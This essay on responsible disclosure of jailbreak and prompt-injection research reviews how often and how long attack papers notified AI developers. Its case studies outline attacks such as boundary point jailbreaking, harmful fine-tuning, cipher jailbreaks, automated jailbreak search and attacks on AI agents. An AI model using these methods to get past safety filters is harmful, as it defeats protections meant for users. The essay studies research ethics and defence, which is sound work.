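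The researchers wanted to find out how closely academic attacks resembled real ones, so they had no particular need to count notices. Still, some of their results help explain why notice may have received little attention. Only 20% of the papers, or about 18, included experiments on machine learning systems in real use, which covered very popular public models as well as commercial products. Most of the other authors tested models they had built or trained themselves on standard datasets, so there was often no obvious company to tell.

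Meanwhile, the share of papers that released their code rose from about a quarter in 2019 to about two thirds in 2021. Apruzzese and colleagues rightly welcomed this as good for reproducibility. But as attacks moved from test models to products, releasing code also made a working attack more likely to become public along with the paper.

The review also noted that academics had trouble reaching people in industry. The researchers suggested that companies could set up bug bounties with clear rules or assign staff to handle researchers' requests. They wanted this mainly so that academics could study more realistic systems, but an author with an attack to report would have needed the same contacts.

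Anyone wanting to know how often authors notified developers in those years would have to read the 88 papers again. The 18 or so that tested real systems would be a good place to start. In one of them, a projected human figure made a self-driving system stop the car, so there was clearly a manufacturer to notify.

### What the counts leave out

The three recent audits would classify the same behaviour differently. Suppose the student's jailbreak works on two companies' chatbots, and she writes to one of them an hour before posting her preprint. Sri Ramulu and colleagues would count her paper as one that mentions disclosure. Koch and colleagues would record a partial disclosure, because she had not told everyone responsible. Happe and Cito might put her paper in their category for bypasses that authors disclosed to the model's developer.

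All three counts recorded whether authors reported telling someone, but not how long the developer had before publication. The 16 security papers that reported full disclosure may have followed anywhere from a few days to months of notice. We therefore can't tell from the 70% how many authors gave the 45 to 90 days that IEEE S&P recommended, or how many flaws were fixed. Koch and colleagues noticed that none of the papers described any effort beyond sending the report to make sure the flaw was fixed.

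The audits also miss authors who gave notice without mentioning it. Koch and colleagues think this is unlikely because some privacy authors did report their disclosures, but that is weak evidence, since others may have given notice and not reported it. A better reason, at least for security papers, is that authors benefit from mentioning it. According to earlier work that Koch and colleagues cite, reviewers sometimes treat the official identifiers given to newly discovered flaws as a sign that research is important, so authors who have obtained an identifier have good reason to include it. A jailbreak report may not lead to an identifier, so jailbreak researchers have less to gain from describing their emails to the company, and a paper that doesn't mention notice is weaker evidence that none was given.

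Counts based on conference papers also include only those that were accepted. If a conference rejects authors who notified no one, or asks them to notify someone before acceptance, its published papers will make the field look more careful than it is. As Sri Ramulu and colleagues point out, the counts also leave out authors who abandon a paper on ethical grounds. That omission makes the field look less careful than it is, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

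Most of the papers also appeared before the rules became stricter, so the audits provide a baseline for measuring change. Happe and Cito expect the new rules to produce more writing about harm but not necessarily more action, because authors can meet most of the requirements by describing who might be harmed. A later count should therefore record ethics sections and notices to developers separately. If almost all papers had ethics sections but the share reporting notices had not changed, that would support their prediction.

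### Counting notice in jailbreak papers

None of these audits sampled jailbreak or prompt injection papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR or the ACL conferences. A study of those papers would first have to identify which ones had somebody to notify. An attack on a commercial chatbot clearly qualifies, while one that works only on the authors' own test model does not. Attacks on models that anyone can download need their own category, because the developers may be unable to change copies already in use but could still warn users or adjust the next version. The researchers should also record whether each technique was new, because the ACL rule applies only to previously unpublished ones.

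They would then need to list every developer whose model the authors attacked successfully and every developer the authors said they had told. A simple yes or no would not show whether some developers had been left out. For example, in one of the privacy papers in the sample drawn by Koch and colleagues, the authors notified the 23 companies named in the main text, which implied that they had not told the unnamed ones. Jailbreak papers often report results for several models, and their authors could easily write to the best-known company and leave out the others.

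As well as each developer's name, the researchers should record when the authors gave it notice and when the attack first became public, whether in a preprint, on OpenReview or in released code. They could then calculate the actual notice period. They would also have to check whether the first public version contained the working prompts, and compare it with later versions, since authors might add a disclosure statement only after a reviewer asks for one. The researchers could also consult the completed checklists that ACL conferences now publish.

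When a paper doesn't mention notifying anyone, the researchers could ask its authors whether they did. Some would not answer, and those who had given notice would probably be more eager to reply, but even a partial response would show how often authors give notice without reporting it. Developers could also check their own records, if they were willing to share them.

ICLR would be a particularly good source because its rejected and withdrawn submissions remain public. Researchers could compare them with the accepted papers to see whether authors who gave notice were more likely to be accepted, which is impossible at conferences that keep rejected work private. The study would need many more than 23 papers. If the true shares were 50% in one group and 70% in the other, researchers would need about 93 papers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

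## Papers whose authors notified developers first

The audits could not measure notice periods, so the dates for attacks on AI models have to come from authors' published disclosure statements. Across five papers from 2025 and 2026, some developers had about five months' notice, while others may have had none. Several developers acknowledged the attack and two were working on mitigations, but none of the researchers reported a completed fix.

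Two earlier papers appeared about 90 days after developers were notified, an interval common in software security. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 that they could extract ChatGPT's training data, and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later, on 28 November. For *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023 and published in March 2024.

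### From no notice to five months

Notice periods vary among the newer papers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the longest notice for *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, sending technical reports to the safety teams of four companies on 21 January 2026, before submitting the paper. It became public in June. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI and Anthropic at least six weeks' notice for *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

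*No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported an attack on fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a company's model further on their own data. Rivasseau (2026) tried to tell three companies about the jailbreak in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* and had trouble reaching two of them. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI agents, including OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google Assistant, in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*. They posted their preprint in September 2026 while they were still notifying the companies.

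| Paper | Date of notice | First public version | Days between | Developer's response | What the authors withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazdan and colleagues | OpenAI: 17 January 2025, formal report 23 January; Anthropic: before publication, no date given | 21 February 2025 or later | At least 35 for OpenAI | OpenAI paid a bounty on 21 February; both companies confirmed that they understood the attack and gave permission to publish | Nothing reported |
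| Wang and colleagues | OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic: 21 January 2026 | June 2026 | 131 to 160 | None reported | Harmful requests removed from the prompt templates; raw results encrypted |
| Davies and colleagues | OpenAI and Anthropic: at least six weeks before publication | 28 January 2026 or later | At least 42 | Both replicated the attack and were working on mitigations | Code, attack strings and some details of the method |
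| Rivasseau | Anthropic: April and 20 May 2026; OpenAI and Google: 20 May | 9 June 2026 or later | At least 40 for Anthropic, 20 for the others | OpenAI replied within days; one Anthropic researcher replied; Google did not | Code |
| Szczepaniak and colleagues | Still under way | September 2026 | None for companies not yet told | None reported | Public release of the dataset and prompt generator; product-specific details |

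A date marked "or later" in the table is the latest date mentioned in the paper, so that version cannot have appeared earlier. The notice periods for Kazdan and colleagues and for Rivasseau are therefore minimums for those versions, and the true notice may have been much longer. It could in principle have been shorter if an earlier version appeared without the late entries.

Only Wang and colleagues clearly exceeded 90 days, the upper figure given by IEEE S&P. The notice at AISI was "at least" six weeks, which is three days short of that conference's lower figure of 45 days, but it may have been longer. The September preprint would probably have violated the ACL's 30-day minimum, because some of the companies had not heard about the attack.

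How much notice Kazdan and colleagues gave OpenAI depends on which message started the notice period. They first told OpenAI about the attack on 17 January and submitted it as a security bug on 23 January. OpenAI paid the bounty 35 days after the first message and 29 days after the formal report. If the researchers had published that day under the present ACL rule, an editor would have had to decide whether the informal message counted. The ACL's wording favours the earlier date, since it requires authors to notify the developer but doesn't require a particular form.

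The AISI researchers do not say exactly when they notified the companies, and the dates of their experiments do not settle it. They attacked the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5 on 6 and 7 November 2025, and describe those on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they stood on 27 November. The paper cites web pages visited on 28 January 2026, so at least 82 days passed between the OpenAI experiments and publication. OpenAI could have received the findings in November or several weeks later, and "at least six weeks" would be true either way. Both companies probably already knew about the tests, because the researchers used accounts exempt from the usual bans and Anthropic supplied some of the test questions, but this does not mean they knew the attacks had succeeded.

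A long notice period is also not necessarily useful. The models that Wang and colleagues attacked included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, which were already old in January 2026. A developer has little reason to repair a model it expects to retire, although it might use the report to test a newer one. For newer models in the same study, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, five months was enough time to act, but readers of the June version cannot tell whether any developer did, because the researchers did not update the disclosure statement between submitting the paper and posting it.

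These five papers are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often authors give notice or how long the notice period usually lasts. Each gives the researchers' account, and a company that did not reply may still have acted on the report. If a developer persuades a researcher to wait indefinitely, or a researcher gives up after a legal threat, there may never be a paper with a disclosure statement. Published timelines therefore probably make relations between researchers and companies look smoother than they are. Readers also cannot tell from these timelines whether anyone used the attack during the notice period, which matters most to the people the period is meant to protect.

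### What the companies did with the notice

The two companies that AISI had notified responded most strongly. According to Davies and colleagues, both reproduced the attack with AISI and had "active mitigation efforts" by the time the paper appeared. That phrase could mean anything from a finished filter to a team that has started work, so it does not show that users were safer on the day of publication than six weeks earlier.

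The researchers explain that a company cannot fix the problem with a single patch, because their attack relies on properties shared by all safeguards of the same general type. They recommend that companies keep checking individual requests but also look for suspicious patterns across many of them. Developing one attack took hundreds of thousands of requests and set off many alarms, so a company that knew what to look for could block the account long before the attacker succeeded. Six weeks may be enough to start such monitoring, even though the underlying weakness remains.

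Advance notice also improved the paper. Anthropic shared early findings from its own work on defences, and the researchers included an appendix on measures that would make the attack slower or harder. Anthropic also confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack of this kind that had succeeded against its safeguards, and OpenAI confirmed a similar claim about its own. A researcher who publishes without notice has to base claims of novelty on the published literature, and may not know about attacks that outsiders have reported privately.

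The companies' replication is especially valuable because AISI did not release its code, so outside researchers cannot rerun the experiments. Both companies had good reason to doubt the result, yet they reproduced it. Readers have only the researchers' own statement that this happened, but the two companies are named and could easily contradict it if it were false.

In the fine-tuning case, OpenAI acknowledged the vulnerability within five weeks of the first report and paid a bounty. The payment is good evidence that staff took the report seriously, but Kazdan and colleagues do not mention a fix or say that they tested the service again. They propose two partial defences, but warn that neither stops all attacks and that each had little effect on its own.

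The researchers mention the bounty in their paper's abstract. A bounty, like an official vulnerability identifier, can help persuade reviewers that a finding matters, which gives authors a selfish reason to notify developers. But Rivasseau notes that explicit bounties rarely cover jailbreaks.

Rivasseau is the only one of the five to look for changes after notifying the companies. On 5 June 2026, 16 days after the reports to Google, Gemini 3 Flash seemed to give shorter and less harmful answers to the attack. Google had not replied. The change might have been a response to the reports, an unrelated update or chance. Chance is a real possibility because the main experiments used only five attempts per setting and Rivasseau gives no figures for the later check.

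The evidence about Anthropic is a little more specific. Rivasseau had told the company that the easiest way to stop the current form of the attack was to prevent users from switching off the model's reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. By 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, its first model to return an error when a user tries to switch reasoning off. Rivasseau would like to believe that the report played a part but does not claim to know. The change matches the advice, which suggests some influence, but companies were already moving in that direction, and Anthropic had probably settled how its new model would work before the second report on 20 May. Even with the change, the same method could still get past the separate filters that screen requests.

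Researchers could produce much better evidence with a little extra work. They could run the same prompts many times on the same model before reporting the attack, two weeks afterwards, and just before publication, and run an older, well-known attack on the same days. If both attacks became less effective, a general update would be the more likely explanation. If only the new attack did, the notice would be a more plausible cause. The test would still miss measures such as closer monitoring of accounts, which leave the model's answers unchanged until the company blocks someone.

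### When a report gets no reply

Of the three companies in the cipher case, only OpenAI replied through the channel that Rivasseau first used. That channel was OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content, and support staff answered within days. They received a full transcript of the attack on GPT-5.5 and said they had passed the findings to the responsible teams. The account doesn't include a response from those teams.

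Rivasseau wrote to Anthropic's user safety address in April and again on 20 May, and received no meaningful feedback. After finding no other way to report a jailbreak, Rivasseau emailed several of Anthropic's safety researchers at the addresses printed in their papers. One answered, accepted a detailed report on two models, and promised to pass it on to the relevant teams.

The student whose first message has gone unanswered for two weeks could do the same. An employee who has written about jailbreaks is more likely to understand the report than a general support desk, and can find the right colleagues. But this employee may have no authority to handle reports, in which case the working attack stays in one person's inbox. The student would do better to describe the problem in general terms first and send the prompts only after someone has agreed to take them, as Rivasseau did with the details.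 She should also keep a record of her official messages to show that she tried that route first.

To notify Google, Rivasseau used the reporting function inside Gemini twice on the same day and attached screenshots. Ordinary users can report bad answers the same way, so the two reports may have been lost among many complaints and never reached anyone who works on security. It is debatable whether Google had notice at all. Rivasseau's account would probably satisfy the ACL, but under the NeurIPS Code a reviewer could object if Google had a disclosure procedure that Rivasseau did not follow. The reports made no difference to Gemini users unless they led to the improvement in June.

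Wang and colleagues sent their reports directly to the four companies' safety teams but do not say how they found those teams. They mention no reply from any of the companies. They wrote their statement when they submitted the paper, so the companies could have answered later. The researchers might also have left out a routine acknowledgement. They do not say whether the warning helped.

### Informing a developer and asking its permission

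Researchers who inform a developer about an attack, ideally giving the paper's publication date, still decide when to publish, whereas asking permission lets the developer refuse. Many disclosure statements leave it unclear whether the researchers informed the developer or asked permission, but Kazdan and colleagues are explicit. OpenAI and Anthropic each endorsed a sentence saying that the company had understood the vulnerability and "gave us permission to publish".

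Researchers can have good reasons to ask for written permission. Experiments that make a commercial model unsafe may break the terms of service, and a bounty programme may limit what participants can reveal. A doctoral student has more to fear from a dispute with a large company than a government body does. Permission removes much of that risk, though Kazdan and colleagues do not explain why they sought it. A statement endorsed by the company also comes close to confirming that it received notice. The accounts by Wang and colleagues and by Rivasseau lack such confirmation.

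Permission does not show that publication is safe, however. Neither endorsement mentions a repair. A company might agree to publication because it has fixed the problem, considers the attack minor, or knows it cannot stop the paper. The people who might suffer from misuse have no say in the agreement.

A company's permission also covers only its own products. The fine-tuning attack worked on openly available models from other developers too, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral, and the researchers do not report contacting the organisations that released them. The two companies that gave permission were therefore only some of those affected. The researchers write that they published partly to forewarn other providers, but the paper reached those providers and attackers at the same time. Because the same attack often works on many models, permission from the first company to reply could wrongly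 suggest that everyone affected had agreed.

The greater danger is that reviewers could come to expect permission. If authors needed it, a company could block an embarrassing paper by refusing or not answering. Rivasseau would have had to wait indefinitely for Google. A company might also agree only if the authors removed its name or softened a result, and readers would have no way of knowing. None of the conference rules discussed earlier requires permission outright, although the NeurIPS Code could in effect require it if a developer's own procedure did.

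Researchers can get most of the benefits of advance notice without giving the company a veto. The student could send the developer a draft, say she plans to publish on 1 June, and ask it to tell her by 20 May about any factual errors or any specific repair that needs more time. If the company explained that a filter would be ready on 10 June, she would have a good reason to wait nine days. If it objected only to the publicity, she could publish as planned and record the objection in her disclosure statement. If it didn't reply, she would publish on 1 June, as under the ACL rule.

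The AISI paper reports that the researchers disclosed their findings to the companies, describes what the companies did, and gives the researchers' own reasons for publishing. It does not mention permission. The researchers argue that defenders of many kinds of AI systems need to know about this class of attack, that skilled attackers are probably exploring similar ideas already, and that the recommended monitoring would make systems safer. The argument about attackers is the weakest, because the researchers present no evidence of such attempts and needed months to develop the attack themselves. The other two are more convincing because readers can judge them from the paper. Giving these reasons makes the researchers answerable for the decision to publish, whereas merely stating that a company gave permission shifts part of that responsibility to a company whose reasons remain private.

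### Publishing part of the work while notice runs

Authors who post a paper before the notice period ends can withhold the parts that would help attackers most, but a skilled reader might be able to rebuild them. Of the five papers, only the one by Davies and colleagues describes a test of whether readers could do this. They withheld their code, the attack strings that worked against the two companies' products, and several details that made the method more efficient and stable. They printed one string, which they had found by attacking a simple filter built for the experiment. They then watched experienced research engineers try to implement the attack from the public text, and concluded that doing so would take substantial further research.

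This is a sensible test that other authors could copy. Its value depends on the engineers' skill and how long they had, neither of which the researchers specify. The protection also weakens as other groups publish improvements or AI coding tools make the missing work easier. Still, a failed attempt by capable people is much better evidence than the authors' impression that they have left out enough. The student could ask a colleague who has not seen her prompts to spend a day trying to reproduce the jailbreak from her draft.

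Wang and colleagues' safeguards look weaker. They released their code and a library of prompt templates, with placeholders in place of the harmful requests. This hides offensive examples but does not disable the attack, because the templates are meant to work with any request a user inserts. The repository also includes a set of harmful requests from a public test collection and a short demonstration script. These materials make it easier for other researchers to verify the results, as intended, but also easier for anyone else to use the attack.

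Wang and colleagues took more care with their raw results, which contain the models' harmful answers. They encrypted the file and gave reviewers the password in an appendix. This protects the file while the paper is confidential, but authors using this method must remove the password before they post the same text as a preprint. The long notice period matters more here than the partial release, because by June the four companies had had the findings for more than four months.

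Rivasseau withheld only the code and plans to release it once companies have mitigated the attack and the code has become useless. The public text outlines the procedure and includes sample exchanges, so a competent programmer would probably not lose much time. It also includes a statement that the findings will stay unreleased for now to give the companies time to respond. This presumably dates from a confidential submission, since the paper is now public. Authors who turn a submission into a preprint should reread the disclosure section for such promises, particularly if they made the same promise to a developer.

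Szczepaniak and colleagues relied on partial publication more than the others, because they posted before they had finished notifying anyone. Their preprint names all nine products and reports success rates from 43% to 83%, from 30 trials per product. They say they left out product-specific details and that the text contains no working attack on any named product. They ran the experiments on their own accounts with invented data, so the tests themselves did not expose other users.

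Even so, withholding product-specific details may not protect the companies very much. The researchers stress that the same attack works unchanged on products from different companies, and they print general examples of it, so a reader might need few details about a particular product to carry it out. In the researchers' favour, others had already demonstrated related attacks in public, including one on Google's Gemini in 2024, so some of the companies knew about the general problem. The preprint also describes a method for detecting the attack, which could help companies that had not yet received a message. But detection worked less well on long documents at a fixed setting, and the researchers had not tested it against attackers who adapt to it.

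The researchers plan to release the generator, a program that produces attack prompts for training detectors, to the public only after every affected company has received notice and had a "standard remediation window". Vetted researchers can already request access for defensive work, so an outside researcher could obtain the generator before one of the companies has heard about the attack. The preprint does not explain how the vetting works or how long the window lasts. If the researchers had told all the companies first and posted the preprint a week later, they would have avoided most of this difficulty and lost little priority.

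The release date for withheld material also matters. In the agentic commerce case, the companies knew from the start when the researchers would release their code. Szczepaniak and colleagues tied the release to the end of a process that they control but had not completed. Rivasseau tied it to mitigations that outsiders may be unable to confirm. A promise with no date protects users for longer, but it removes the deadline that is supposed to make a developer act, and other researchers cannot count on ever seeing the code. When companies can make an attack harder but cannot prevent it, as in the AISI case, keeping the attack strings private permanently is easier to justify, provided that the companies and some independent researchers can still test against them.

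## Papers whose authors did not notify, and their reasons

Happe and Cito found no paper on hacking agents whose authors reported a safeguard bypass to the model's developer, but the lack of a report does not show why there was none. In a few other attack papers, the authors give their reasons. They argue that the class of attack is known, that the attack itself is already public, that no patch is possible, or that prompt publication warns users and other developers. Even if sound, these arguments may justify only publishing without delay, since an author can still notify the developer on the day the paper appears.

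### The explanations in ADVERSA and REPRO

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, used an AI model trained to write attacks against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them on the first attempt. Owiredu-Ashley notified no developer before publication "because no novel technical vulnerability was identified", and adds that earlier papers had described the general approaches that worked. But Owiredu-Ashley withheld the successful prompts, saying their exact wording could help attackers.

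These two decisions are hard to reconcile. If the exact wording would help an attacker, a developer could use it too, for instance to test a filter or search for similar requests. Other researchers can ask Owiredu-Ashley for the prompts, so strangers might have them before the companies do. The best defence of the decision not to notify is that the experiment was small. It had one conversation for each combination of model and harmful task, so a developer would have learned little about how reliably any prompt worked.

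Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, present a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically. They report that it succeeded with every harmful request they tried, on 36 models. They say they notified no company before submitting the paper. Their reasons are that the harmful requests came from public benchmarks on which the companies' models are tested all the time, that their techniques came from published work, and that they were not releasing the full collection of successful attacks. Any company whose model they tested can ask for the attacks that worked on that model. In future, they intend to notify companies before submission when their results include "previously unreported attack structures".

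The point about benchmarks is weak because a benchmark contains requests that a model should refuse, not the prompts that get past the refusal. A developer may have known for years that people ask its chatbot for malware and still not know which wording now gets an answer. The offer to supply attacks on request helps only a developer that has come across the paper, and by then anyone else can read it and run the program Alotaibi and Ahmed have released.

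Their point about published techniques is stronger, but their own results count against it. They write that the program frequently found "novel combinations absent from the initial library" of techniques, and that one such combination consistently worked across model families. It is debatable whether a new combination is a new structure, but their plan for future papers would probably have required notice for this paper. In their favour, the program's starting prompts were enough in more than half of the 211 cases with detailed records, which suggests it often had little to invent. But in most runs those prompts included attacks that had succeeded earlier in the study, so the figure cannot show that published techniques alone would have worked.

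Notifying the companies might also have strengthened the paper. The same AI model was used to determine when the search had succeeded and to calculate the reported success rate, so any harmless answer it misclassified as a jailbreak counted as a success. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge this and call for an independent check. The companies could have provided one, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they replicated the attack by Davies and colleagues.

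### When the class of attack is known

Developers have known for years that users can word prompts to get around a model's refusals, and a report that only repeats this wastes the time of staff who have more serious reports to read. If a student tries ten published jailbreaks on a new chatbot and three still work, the developer could have run the same test. The ACL takes a similar view, since its 30-day rule covers only previously unpublished techniques.

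However, researchers can still find new working instances of a known class of attack. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) recalls finding about a hundred flaws in websites in the early 2010s and reporting each one to the site's developers. The types of flaw were well known, but developers who knew about them still needed to hear that their own site had one.

Notice can be even more useful when developers already know a class of attack, because those who have built a filter can act quickly on news of what it misses. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) studied how several products that connect AI models to outside tools handle text from other people's servers. The researchers had read the products' code and documentation but had not attacked them, and the behaviour they described was intended, so they did not regard their account as a vulnerability disclosure. They promised to notify the maintainers before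 calling any named product exploitable. They made an exception for one product, whose maintainers already filtered such text but against a narrower range of attacks than the researchers had in mind. The researchers thought telling these maintainers was the more valuable step and had begun to do so.

The value of notifying a developer therefore depends on whether the message would contain something the developer could not get from the literature. The literature already shows that role-play sometimes works, but it probably would not include a prompt that recently worked on a named version of the model, with a record of the answer.

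### When the attack is already public

Delaying a paper does not protect anyone from an attack that is already public. In *Blind Compliance*, Ackles and Whitson (2026) analyse a jailbreak that its maker had already published and publicly takes credit for. They considered whether their paper might make such jailbreaks more common or more effective, but concluded that it was more likely to help security researchers, because jailbreaks circulate freely in the communities that make them but get little study elsewhere. Their ethics section does not mention telling the developer.

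An embargo on their paper would have kept little from attackers. But that reasoning concerns the paper's effect on readers and does not show that the developer had seen the jailbreak. The developer's staff may well have seen it, since the jailbreak's maker was not hiding it. If the researchers were unsure, they could have sent the developer a link and a two-line message without delaying the paper.

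The argument is harder to apply when an author combines public facts. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares the security of isolated environments where AI systems run code, and gives a separate disclosure decision for each relevant finding. One product, e2b, was locked to a version of a component with publicly recorded flaws. The decision was "no embargo required", because the version and the flaws were already public and only the connection between them was new. For a new finding about another product, arrakis, the plan was to tell the maintainers before publication.

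This is a sensible way to organise the decisions, but linking a product to the flawed component also helps attackers, who no longer have to check which products use it. How much this helps depends on how easily others could have found the link. Here, anyone could have found it by looking up the version number, so a long wait would have achieved little. A message to the company could still have prompted it to update the component.

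A second report can also succeed where the first did not. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a researcher named Green made the original flaw public in May 2026, and Green said the companies did not acknowledge that it had security implications. The paper's team reported it again, with full technical details and early findings from public datasets. They found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 passwords, keys and other credentials in those datasets. All the model companies acknowledged the report, and afterwards the team could no longer carry out the attacks. The companies may have been working on a repair since May, but it is at least as likely that evidence of real exposure persuaded them to act. If the team had not reported the flaw because it was already public, the companies might have gone on underestimating it.

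### When no patch is possible

Carlini gives the best-known version of this argument. He thinks the timing of publication should depend on how hard the flaw is to fix. If a system's developers can prevent an attack by repairing the flaw, he says authors should give them time to do so. For a flaw that is much harder to fix, he imagines someone breaking a standard encryption method. A new method would not protect encrypted files that attackers had already copied, and each day of secrecy would let more people trust the broken one. He thinks authors should publish quickly in that case, although he allows for a brief warning to the most prominent targets.

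He illustrates the argument with his own decisions, some of which he made with co-authors.

| Flaw | What the people responsible could do | What Carlini did |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on his university's enrolment system | Little, because its builders had left | Kept it private for four years |
| Way to tamper with the images in public training datasets | Add integrity checks | Told the datasets' owners, who did so before publication |
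| Extraction of training data from ChatGPT | Change the online service | Gave OpenAI 90 days |
| Extraction of training data from models already released | Nothing that a delay would help with | Published as soon as he found the attacks |
| Attack on Glaze, which alters artists' pictures to hinder AI training | Improve future versions, but not pictures already online | Sent the makers a draft to check for errors, but did not wait for a patch |

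Carlini's decisions depend on what users could do with the information as well as on how difficult a repair is. The flaw in the enrolment system was technically simple, but there was nobody to fix it, which on the spectrum alone might seem a reason to publish. He kept quiet because attackers could have used the flaw immediately, students had to use the system, and no other university was likely to adopt it. Artists, however, could stop relying on Glaze once they heard that it did not work.

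The developer of a commercial chatbot can partly address a jailbreak by filtering prompts or restricting a risky feature, even if the underlying weakness remains. Rivasseau described jailbreak findings as "inherently complex to fix" and gave the companies more time for that reason, whereas the argument recommends giving less time when a flaw is hard to fix.

Lohn and Hoffman (2022) give good evidence in the CSET brief *Securing AI* that repairs can be poor. In one competition to protect image classifiers, the winning entry cut accuracy from 79% to 62%, and the same kind of attack still worked more than half the time. People draw opposite conclusions from facts like these. Lohn and Hoffman cite a British government policy of not disclosing flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", because fixing one flaw would leave it insecure anyway. They worry that applying this policy to machine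 learning would leave users unaware of risks they may need to weigh when deciding, for example, whether to switch off face recognition on their phones.

They advise publishing more working exploits partly because they think attacks on machine learning tend to be unreliable outside the laboratory. That was reasonable for image attacks in 2022, but it fits jailbreaks poorly, because readers can use a published prompt without changing it.

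Sometimes someone other than the model developer is better placed to act on a warning. For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), the author compiled a list of software packages that AI models recommend but that don't exist, so an attacker could register their names. On 29 April 2026, the author sent the list to the security staff of PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, and to the security company Socket, and planned to tell the model developers later. A registry can presumably block a name much faster than a developer can retrain a model. The author could not easily report to npm, the JavaScript registry, because its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports.

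Authors also cannot predict how every company will respond. *Whisper Leak* (2025) began notifying 28 AI providers in June about an attack that exploits information their services reveal indirectly. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced defences by October. Other companies declined to act or never replied, and the paper came out in November. The five-month wait protected customers of those four companies but did much less for customers of the others.

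Notifying developers does not always lead to repairs before publication. For *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), researchers notified 67 suppliers of AI email agents and the tools for building them, and 22 acknowledged the risks. The reports led to 16 official vulnerability identifiers, but those flaws were still unrepaired when the paper came out. The researchers withheld the identifiers to keep attackers from using them to find targets. A critic could reasonably say that the notice had so far protected no one, although the researchers could not have known this in advance.

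The argument against giving notice is strongest for models that anyone can download, since delaying publication does not protect copies already in use. But notifying the developer could still help with the next version. Alotaibi and Ahmed noticed that attacks on older models often worked on newer ones from the same family with little change, though they did not measure this systematically.

### Publication as a warning

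People cannot defend themselves against an attack they have not heard of, and a private message reaches only its recipient. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, point out that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, not the particular attack a researcher has found. Publishing the paper teaches other designers what to avoid, while hiding it leaves the flaw in place for someone else to discover. That can happen quickly. Carlini reports that a week after he and his colleagues published their method of stealing part of a language model, another group published the same attack, which it had found independently.

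The case for openness is especially strong when defence is harder than attack. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) published its attack method because the attack needed little more than one idea and a fine-tuning service, whereas checking a model for the problem depended on details that are easy to miss. The researchers had used only downloadable models and public texts, and had attacked no deployed system, so no developer had a particular service to protect during a notice period. They still restricted access to the compromised models, which people could have misused directly.

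When a system is deployed, authors can usually notify its developers and then publish the warning. Carlini did so with his first research paper, on browser extensions. He and his adviser let the developers fix the individual flaws, then published because other developers would keep making the same kind of mistake. Similarly, OpenAI had changed its service before the model-stealing paper appeared. Hall and colleagues report that security researchers generally prefer to disclose in stages, and expect an attack paper to offer insight or mitigations as well as the attack.

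*PAST2HARM* (2026), a study of jailbreaks on three AI models, defends publishing quickly by comparing a quick, well-documented disclosure with a fuller evaluation six months later. That is a good reason to publish a small study, but a weak reason to refuse a developer 30 days' notice, particularly if those days pass while the author is writing. Some authors may also hurry because they fear a rival will publish first, but getting credit for the work does not make users safer.

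A warning's usefulness depends on who receives it. A business that has built a product on a chatbot can add its own checks or withdraw a feature, but a person targeted by a criminal using the chatbot can do neither.

### Questions to ask before deciding

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends that decisions about releasing jailbreak results take account of severity, how easily an attack transfers to other models, how far attackers could scale it up, and whether anyone can patch the flaw. It also asks whether the published information only documents a weakness or substantially reduces the effort, skill or resources an attacker needs. Those criteria are mainly about what to publish. To decide whether notice would protect anyone, an author could ask:

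- Does the attack work on a product or service that people are using?
- Would the report tell the developer anything new, such as a working prompt, an affected version or evidence of harm?
- If the developer cannot repair the flaw, could it filter, monitor or restrict access within a few weeks?
- Could anyone else reduce the danger, such as a package registry, a dataset host or another company whose model is affected?
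- What could users do if they knew today, and does each day of silence expose more of them to harm that nobody can undo?
- Can attackers already get the working details, or would the paper be their first chance?

If the attack works on a real service and somebody could use the information, the author has good reason to send a report. If users could protect themselves and the details are already circulating, the author might publish the same day the report goes out. A notice period is much easier to justify when users can do little and the paper would contain the first working copy of the attack.

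The student's jailbreak works on a commercial chatbot, her prompt is new, and the people it might harm would gain little from reading about it. She cannot tell from outside whether the company could block the prompt within a month, so she should ask its staff in her report.

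## What developers' reporting policies offer researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic invite researchers to report jailbreaks, but pay for these reports mainly through private programmes whose members sign confidentiality agreements. Most AI companies' policies do not mention AI flaws, and more than a third of the companies have no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw.

### The policies of 264 AI companies

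In the January 2026 version of *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, three University of Edinburgh researchers examine how AI companies handle reports from outsiders. They drew their sample from lists of AI products that Gartner, a market research firm, maintains for software buyers, using nine categories that ranged from foundation models to tools for data scientists. After merging products from the same company, they had 264 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They left out firms that only put someone else's chatbot on their website, so the results may not apply to small businesses that build on other companies' models.

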